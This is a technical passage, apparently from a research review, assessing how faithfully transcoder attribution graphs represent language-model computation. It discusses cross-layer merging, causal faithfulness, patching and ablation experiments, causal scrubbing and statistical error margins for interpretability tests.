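Lange and colleagues found the sharpest disagreement on text from the MIT license, a standard software license that Gemma-2-2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with near certainty.

In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this prediction. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. On this account, the model uses general grammar and adds a small memorized correction. In the cross-layer graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which either identify particular tokens or are active on almost everything, so the prediction looks purely memorized. Lange and colleagues searched the cross-layer graph for a counterpart to the verb-list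 features and didn't find one.

They then tested whether the verb-list features were specific to the license. The features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features at 0.7 times their original strength made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar intervention worked on a license they had invented.

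The steering result is good evidence that the original model's later layers respond to these features in a way that affects verb form. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to produce "sell", because adding a signal to the residual stream can change the output even if the model doesn't usually produce that signal. The missing counterpart is also hard to interpret, because concluding that the cross-layer transcoder skipped a step assumes that the original model performs that step.

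Lange and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The model might retrieve the license from a shallow lookup table. The cross-layer graph would then be right, and the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. They think their theory is a reason to doubt the cross-layer graph, but they have no known mechanism in Gemma to check either graph against.

### The case for merging steps

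Cross-layer transcoders are designed to skip layers because language models often amplify a concept over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that each layer strengthens what earlier ones wrote. When their 18-layer model completed the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaced them all with features in layer 1. For one prompt of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps long in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph.

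Shorter paths are easier to read and less likely to have gaps. If a transcoder misses one feature in a path, a researcher can't trace the path back any further. If a transcoder captured each link with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, a path with seven links would be complete only 48% of the time.

Ameisen and colleagues also describe an interaction that merging can hide. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this mutual reinforcement. They say that if it also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

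Lange and colleagues try to distinguish acceptable merging from skipped steps. They consider merging acceptable when several layers work like one large MLP, adding to the same concept in parallel. A computation has real steps when one layer produces an intermediate result that a later layer turns into something different. To tell these cases apart, they suggest blocking what the later layer reads from the earlier one and checking whether the behavior remains, as it should if the layers work in parallel.

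Amplification doesn't fit neatly into either category. The concept stays the same, but each layer reads what earlier layers wrote, so blocking the connection would probably weaken the result. Whether merging such a chain is a mistake depends on the question. Merging seven Copenhagen features into one loses little when explaining why the model answered "Denmark", but a reader needs the full chain to work out what would happen if layer 5 stopped amplifying the concept.

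### When the predictions are right anyway

The commenter who cared only about wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs also proposed a test, which was to give the Boolean network inputs other than +1 and −1. The idealized lookup table matches the network between those values, but larger inputs separate the two. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1:

- Network: e = ReLU(1.5 + 1.5 − 1) = 2 and g = h = 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1
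- Lookup table: the largest unit is ReLU(1.5 + 1.5 + 0 − 3) = 0, so the output is 0

The lookup table therefore fails by the commenter's own standard, but only on inputs outside the range of the training data.

Lange and colleagues welcomed the idea and wondered whether it was connected to the poor performance of cross-layer transcoders on memorized text, which they could not explain and which ought to be the easiest case. They still held that matching outputs would not be enough. Another commenter argued that a one-layer account might be acceptable, since a single layer could compute the whole function. Lange and colleagues replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original network solved the task, and that this network used two steps.

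The disagreement is narrower than it looks if predictions include the results of interventions, because the lookup table gives the wrong prediction when someone forces e to 0.

### Changing how transcoders learn

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to training, none of which they had tested systematically:

- **Balance activity across layers.** A penalty on large differences in the number of active features would discourage early layers from doing everything. It might also create meaningless features in layers that do little.
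- **Charge for each decoder separately.** Adding up the decoders' lengths would make N decoders cost about N instead of √N. They consider this the most promising change to try first.
- **Limit how far a feature can write.** In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to only five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390. A feature could still skip steps within its five layers.
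- **Reward agreement with neurons.** An extra loss could favor features whose activity follows that of the neurons in the same layer.

One commenter had already tried summing the decoder lengths while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3, and saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers. The tanh function may explain why. In the nine-layer example, summing the lengths inside the function raises the penalty only from tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 to tanh(9) ≈ 1. Removing the advantage would require a separate tanh term for each decoder, which would bring the penalty to 6.9. This informal test is therefore only weak evidence against the general idea.

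Shabalin and Piotrowski tested something close to the last suggestion, using per-layer transcoders. They started each feature near a neuron and added a loss that kept it close to a combination of four neurons. This improved the match between the Jacobians, but it increased unexplained variance by 1.8 percentage points and made the replacement model less accurate. The constraint could also exclude real concepts that the model spreads over dozens of neurons.

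Their preliminary results on two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, support the suspicion about long-range decoders. The larger the share of a feature's output that went to later layers, the less the feature resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They take this to suggest that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the original computation. But a concept that several layers compute together wouldn't resemble any single neuron either, so we would expect the same correlation if the transcoder had merged such concepts successfully.

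Jacobian matching might also discourage skipped steps, although Olah tried it only on a single layer. When the Boolean network's second-layer neuron is active, its slope with respect to each of e, f, g and h is 1. The cross-layer transcoder's prediction for that layer does not depend on them, so the mismatch would add 4 to the penalty. However, the same penalty would discourage merging the Copenhagen features, because each layer of the original model depends on the layers before it.

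In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide the model's own weights into pieces instead of using transcoders, and train those pieces to withstand ablation.

### Sparsity as a simplicity rule

The transcoder goes wrong because more than one mechanism fits the training data, and the sparsity penalty selects a sparse one. In both small networks, this failure has little to do with the hidden effects that make causal faithfulness a risky assumption. No paths cancel in the Boolean network, and its causes are correlated with their effects. For example, forcing e to 0 can change i, and over the 16 inputs, i is 1 half the time when e is 1 but only a sixth of the time when e is 0.

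This resembles the choice between causal graphs that fit the same observations. Frugality favors the graph with the fewest arrows, and in the three-variable example with b = −1 the wrong graph has one arrow fewer. A sparsity penalty likewise favors the explanation that is simplest by its own measure, but the original model need not be simple in that way.

However, the two rules measure simplicity differently. Frugality counts all the arrows in a graph, while a sparsity penalty counts only the features active on each input, however many exist. With ten pairs of inputs, the network would need 21 neurons and a lookup table 1,024 units, so counting arrows would favor the network. But on an input with the answer 1, the network would have 11 active neurons and the table only one active unit, so a sparsity penalty could favor the table.

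Frugality is also a criterion for comparing graphs that connect the same variables, but a transcoder creates its own variables. The lookup table replaces some of the variables e, f, g, h and i with others rather than rearranging the arrows among them, so it is not a Markov-equivalent graph in the strict sense.

Causal faithfulness still has some relevance. When the data are faithful to the true graph, no graph with fewer arrows can fit them, so frugality can go wrong only when causal faithfulness fails. The Boolean network formally violates the assumption because the input determines every neuron, and this allows a direct route from the input to the answer to fit the observations.

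No amount of observational data can distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, whereas a transcoder only has to match the original model approximately, on inputs like those in the training set. Researchers also have the original model, so they can suppress a step that an attribution graph includes or omits and check whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

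## What perturbation experiments can establish

What a perturbation experiment can establish depends on which other parts of the system can respond. In the three-variable example with b = −1, raising X by one unit leaves Y unchanged if Z is free to respond, but lowers Y by one unit if Z is held fixed. An investigator who ran only the first experiment would conclude that X has no effect on Y. Running the second as well would reveal the direct effect and show that something offsets it.

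### Interventions that tolerate cancellation

*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* builds a general method on this kind of experiment. It defines a variable's "most immediate" effects as those the variable reaches only by a direct arrow. Z is a most immediate effect of X, but Y becomes one only when an investigator holds Z fixed, because X also reaches Y through Z. The paper's assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness, is that intervening on a variable always changes its most immediate effects, whatever else the investigator holds fixed. Canceling paths don't violate this assumption, because it doesn't require a change where two routes could offset each other.

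Every variable that affects anything has at least one most immediate effect, which gives the method a place to start:

1. Intervene on each variable alone, and draw an arrow from it to everything that changes.
2. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another, add a direct arrow as well.
3. Test each arrow by intervening on its source while holding fixed the other candidate causes of its target. Delete the arrow if the target does not change.

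In the example, step 1 finds X → Z and Z → Y but misses X → Y. Step 2 adds X → Y because a chain runs from X to Y through Z. Step 3 keeps that arrow because Y falls by one unit when X rises and Z stays fixed. The method recovers all three arrows, whereas the PC algorithm returned X → Z ← Y.

Near-violations are also much rarer than under λ-strong faithfulness. In a linear system, the corresponding strong version of the new assumption holds exactly when every arrow's coefficient is at least λ in size. If the coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each has a probability λ of being too small, so the share of systems violating the assumption is at most λ times the number of arrows. For ten variables and ten arrows, that is at most 10% when λ is 0.01. In simulations by Uhler and colleagues, about 90% of random graphs of that size and average density violated λ-strong faithfulness at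 the same λ. The comparison is rough, because λ limits a correlation in one case and a shift in an average in the other. But the system with b = −0.99 illustrates the difference, since it has a correlation of only 0.007 even though every coefficient is at least 0.99 in size.

The method requires joint interventions. To show that no arrow links two variables, an investigator must block every indirect route between them and then change the source. If there are three separate indirect routes, the investigator must control four variables at once. With single-variable interventions, the method can't distinguish the chain A → B → C from the same chain with an extra arrow from A to C. The number of experiments grows only with the square of the number of variables, but some experiments may involve controlling many variables at once.

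The paper tests the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. When coefficients ranged from −1 to 1 and each intervention shifted a variable by ten standard deviations of the noise, the unrestricted method made about four errors per graph. A second test used coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1, a range meant to create a high risk of path cancellation. Two methods that rely on independence tests made 15 to 19 errors, while the new method made about six with shifts of five standard deviations.

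That second test probably has less to do with cancellation than the paper suggests. With such small coefficients, a two-step route has a strength of at most 0.01, which is too little to offset most direct effects. The older methods more likely failed because the arrows were weak, and strong interventions made them visible. Holding more variables fixed hardly helped. The case for tolerating balanced paths therefore rests mainly on the proof, which also requires each intervention to cut a variable off completely from its causes. Partly suppressing a gene, for example, would not meet this condition.

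### Two ways to patch a feature

A researcher can cut off a component of a language model completely by overwriting its value, but a cross-layer feature is harder to remove because it writes to several layers. Subtracting its contribution at each layer during an ordinary run could count the same effect twice, since the change in layer 2 might itself alter what layer 3 produces. Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this:

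- **Constrained patching** fixes the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers at their original values, apart from the change to the selected feature's own contribution. Only layers after the range can react.
- **Iterative patching** recomputes the features inside the range after each change, so effects can spread there too. Errors also build up, because the transcoder has to encode and decode the altered activations repeatedly.

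Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it limits indirect effects. It works much like holding Z fixed, and the choice of range determines which variables are held fixed. In the earlier example, feature A adds 5 to a logit and activates feature B, which subtracts 5. Suppose that A writes only to layer 3 and B only to layer 6. If a researcher ablates A and ends the range at layer 5, B switches off and the logit does not change. If the range ends at layer 6, B's contribution stays fixed and the logit falls by 5.

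Comparing the two results would show the cancellation. But for their intervention diagrams, Ameisen and colleagues chose the end layer that suppressed the output most. For feature A, this would mean keeping the result of −5 and discarding the result of 0.

Reporting the effect for every end layer would be more informative. If the drop grows when the range extends over one more layer, that layer could contain a counterweight, or the longer range could be removing more of the feature's own writes. A researcher would have to separate the two. Ameisen and colleagues varied the end layer for features representing "Analytics" in the acronym example, but they did so to study where those features act rather than to look for opposition. The graph implied that the effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a longer range would stop the features that assemble "DAG" from responding.

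### What a confirmed edge shows

Perturbation experiments are almost certain to confirm some of the graph's predictions. If a researcher removes the contribution of a direct edge's source and ends the intervention's layer range at the target's layer, the target's input must change by exactly the edge's weight, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced that weight. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

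The informative predictions are about effects further downstream. Suppose a graph shows that A activates B, B activates C and C promotes a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B drops automatically. Whether C and the word also weaken depends on how the original model's layers respond, so the graph's predictions about them could be wrong.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 passed this kind of test. It shows one set of paths for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the last-digit paths weakened and the size paths stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the paths are separate, but weaker evidence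 for any exact account of the arithmetic.

To test many connections at once, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They patched each feature's own layer and the next two, then measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between influence and the size of these changes was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs of features identically.

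This test could reveal some cancellations, which would show up as pairs with high influence but little effect. The three graphs for which Ameisen and colleagues plotted individual pairs had few of these, so strong cancellation between features seems uncommon there. However, a counterweight in the two layers after the ablated feature's layer could not respond to the ablation. The measure also ignores the direction of the change, so a feature that rose when the graph implied it should fall would still count in the graph's favor. Direct edges, which are nearly certain to agree, probably raised the correlation too.

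### How quickly the two models diverge

In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original by applying the same perturbation to both and measuring how each layer's activations changed. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they point in the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 (predicting no change would normally give 1).

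The two figures are consistent. If two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.8, even the best rescaling leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So at this distance the replacement model gets the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in the direction.

The match gets worse with depth. The directions diverge gradually, but the sizes can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size. Per-layer transcoders gave similar directions and a smaller error after one layer, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones. A path from an early feature to the output can span most of an 18-layer model, so a graph's predictions are least reliable over the distances that matter most for explaining an answer.

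This comparison could expose an MLP counterweight that the transcoder had missed, because the original model would respond to the perturbation and the constant error term would not. It could not expose a counterweight that works by changing where the model attends, as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small seems to, because the researchers froze attention in the original model as well. With attention frozen in both, the original and replacement models could respond identically, and both responses could still differ from the original model's response in normal use.

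### Oversized steering and grouped features

Researchers often reverse a feature instead of just switching it off. Ameisen and colleagues usually set it to the negative of its original value, and sometimes to a larger negative multiple. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature barely affected the output until they set it to −5 times its original value. They suspect they need such large changes because their perturbations capture only part of each mechanism.

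That may often be true, but a large change can also overpower a counterweight. In the example with A and B, B's activation follows A's but cannot fall below zero:

| Change to A | Can B respond? | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|
| Set to 0 | yes | 0 |
| Set to 0 | no, its layer is in the patched range | −5 |
| Set to −1 times its value | yes | −5 |
| Set to −5 times its value | yes | −25 |

Reversing A produces exactly the drop that the +5 edge alone would suggest, so the experiment seems to confirm the edge's importance even though ablation has no effect. Stronger interventions made real arrows easier to detect in the linear simulations for causal discovery, but in a nonlinear network they can also push components past the point where they normally balance each other. Ahmad and colleagues saw signs of such a limit when the response of later components leveled off beyond a dose of −1.

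Suppressing a group of features can reveal redundant ones that would each seem unimportant if suppressed alone, but a successful test doesn't show that every feature in the group contributes. Group sizes also differ, which makes steering strengths hard to compare. The "say D_" group had six features and the "say _A" group had one.

Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" and say that a graph should ideally predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other. A useful step toward that would be to ablate single features to exactly zero, once with attention frozen and once with it free. A large difference between the two results would show that the graph omits an important response to the ablation.

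### Swapping in values from other inputs

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, sets a stricter standard. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, summarize it as two requirements:

- If an explanation treats two values of a component as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other must not affect performance.
- If an explanation treats a component as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on other inputs must not affect performance.

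Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss. The circuit that determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine edges.

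Gao and colleagues tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The circuits still performed their tasks, and removing them from the full models severely damaged performance. But Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are "not fully faithful" by the standard of causal scrubbing. When they reduced each component to two possible values, the circuits could still perform only some of the tasks. They also found causal scrubbing's requirement for irrelevant components much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

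The two tests can give different results when components cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit on half of all inputs and subtracts 5 on the rest, while another always does the opposite. Each averages zero, so freezing both at their averages never changes the logit, and both appear irrelevant. If a researcher instead takes their values from two separately chosen inputs, the values no longer always cancel, and half the time the logit shifts up or down by 10.

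Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual internal values should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method should rarely make a circuit look better than it is. This argument is reasonable support for the claim that a circuit is sufficient for a task, but it does not show that the components outside the circuit do nothing.

They also point out that swapping activations between paired prompts can miss components that handle information the two prompts share. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the swap doesn't disturb the components that copy the name, and the resulting circuit omits them.

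Their strongest evidence came from predicting failures on new inputs. In the circuit for counting nested brackets, an attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to treat a nested list as unnested. The complete model failed this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that only happened to match the model on the original examples would probably not have led to this prediction.

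### Searching for damaging combinations

Bushnaq and colleagues trained for resistance to ablation. They divided 24 weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. For each token, a separate network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 0 should be safe to remove wholly or partly, regardless of how much of the other unimportant pieces is removed. On average, 205 pieces per token had an importance above 0.

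Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a weaker test than removing them in every combination. If one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count both as important. Their requirement also excludes a lookup table with one piece for each training example. Each piece could give the right output with all the others removed, but leaving some of the others in place would make the output wrong.

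Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so training uses two kinds of sample. In one, the amount removed from each unimportant piece is random. In the other, an optimization procedure looks for the amounts that do the most damage. Random removal raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The deliberate search did far more harm, and its effect grew with the number of search steps:

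| Search steps | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of 0 means identical predictions, while 40 means the altered model gives almost no probability to words that are likely under the original. Altering supposedly unimportant pieces together can therefore severely change the model's predictions.

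Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, but they do not want complete robustness. A sufficiently thorough search could exploit random interference from weights that play no meaningful part in the answer, and requiring robustness to this interference might exclude good explanations. They suggest asking whether a decomposition survives the ablations that researchers would realistically perform. This seems sensible for editing a model, but it is less reassuring as evidence that no hidden backup exists, because a backup might appear only under an unusual combination of ablations.

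### How much results vary from sample to sample

Even a well-designed perturbation gives different results on different prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual inputs and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. The standard deviation often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with a fast gradient-based method.

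The paper also redrew the prompts in each dataset 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a new circuit each time. Two such circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. At that overlap, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable.

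Changing the method can matter even more. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a sentence with a year later than one already mentioned. Two versions of the search found circuits with 10 and 28 connections, which disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts. The circuits were almost equally good by this measure, but their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections.

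Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what a component does on different prompts. An average can then hide the component's effect. For example, a component that raises a logit by 5 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 5 on the other half has an average effect of zero, though its effect would still show in the standard deviation, which is 5. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it describes a single prompt.

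Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a way to put error limits on such tests. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers, and choose a score between 0 and 1 for each test. If they sample tests independently and fix the number n in advance, the following margin holds with 95% confidence:

- margin of error = √(ln(40) / 2n)

Twenty tests give a margin of 0.30, and reducing it to 0.05 requires 738. The formula doesn't apply directly to Anthropic's correlation of 0.72, but it suggests that 20 prompts can establish little about prompts in general.

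Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks good enough, which makes the usual margin invalid. Asiaee uses wider margins that stay valid however often someone looks. The simplest version needs about 4,200 tests to reach a margin of 0.05, instead of 738. A more efficient version, which needs fewer tests when scores vary little, reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small.

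The method also lets researchers concentrate tests on suspected failures without distorting the average. Suppose 1% of the interventions covered by a claim belong to a suspicious group, and a researcher draws half the tests from that group and half from the full set. About 50.5% of the tests will then come from the suspicious group. Weighting each of those by about 0.02 and every other test by 2 restores the original proportions.

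A certified average applies only to the interventions the researchers chose to cover. If they ablate one feature at a time, they will not detect two features that can each substitute for the other, however many tests they run. If they also ablate pairs, they will detect this redundancy only if they sample the right pair. With 1,000 active features and a single redundant pair, 738 randomly chosen pairs would include it with a probability of about 0.15%. A search for the most damaging combination is more likely to find the pair, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.
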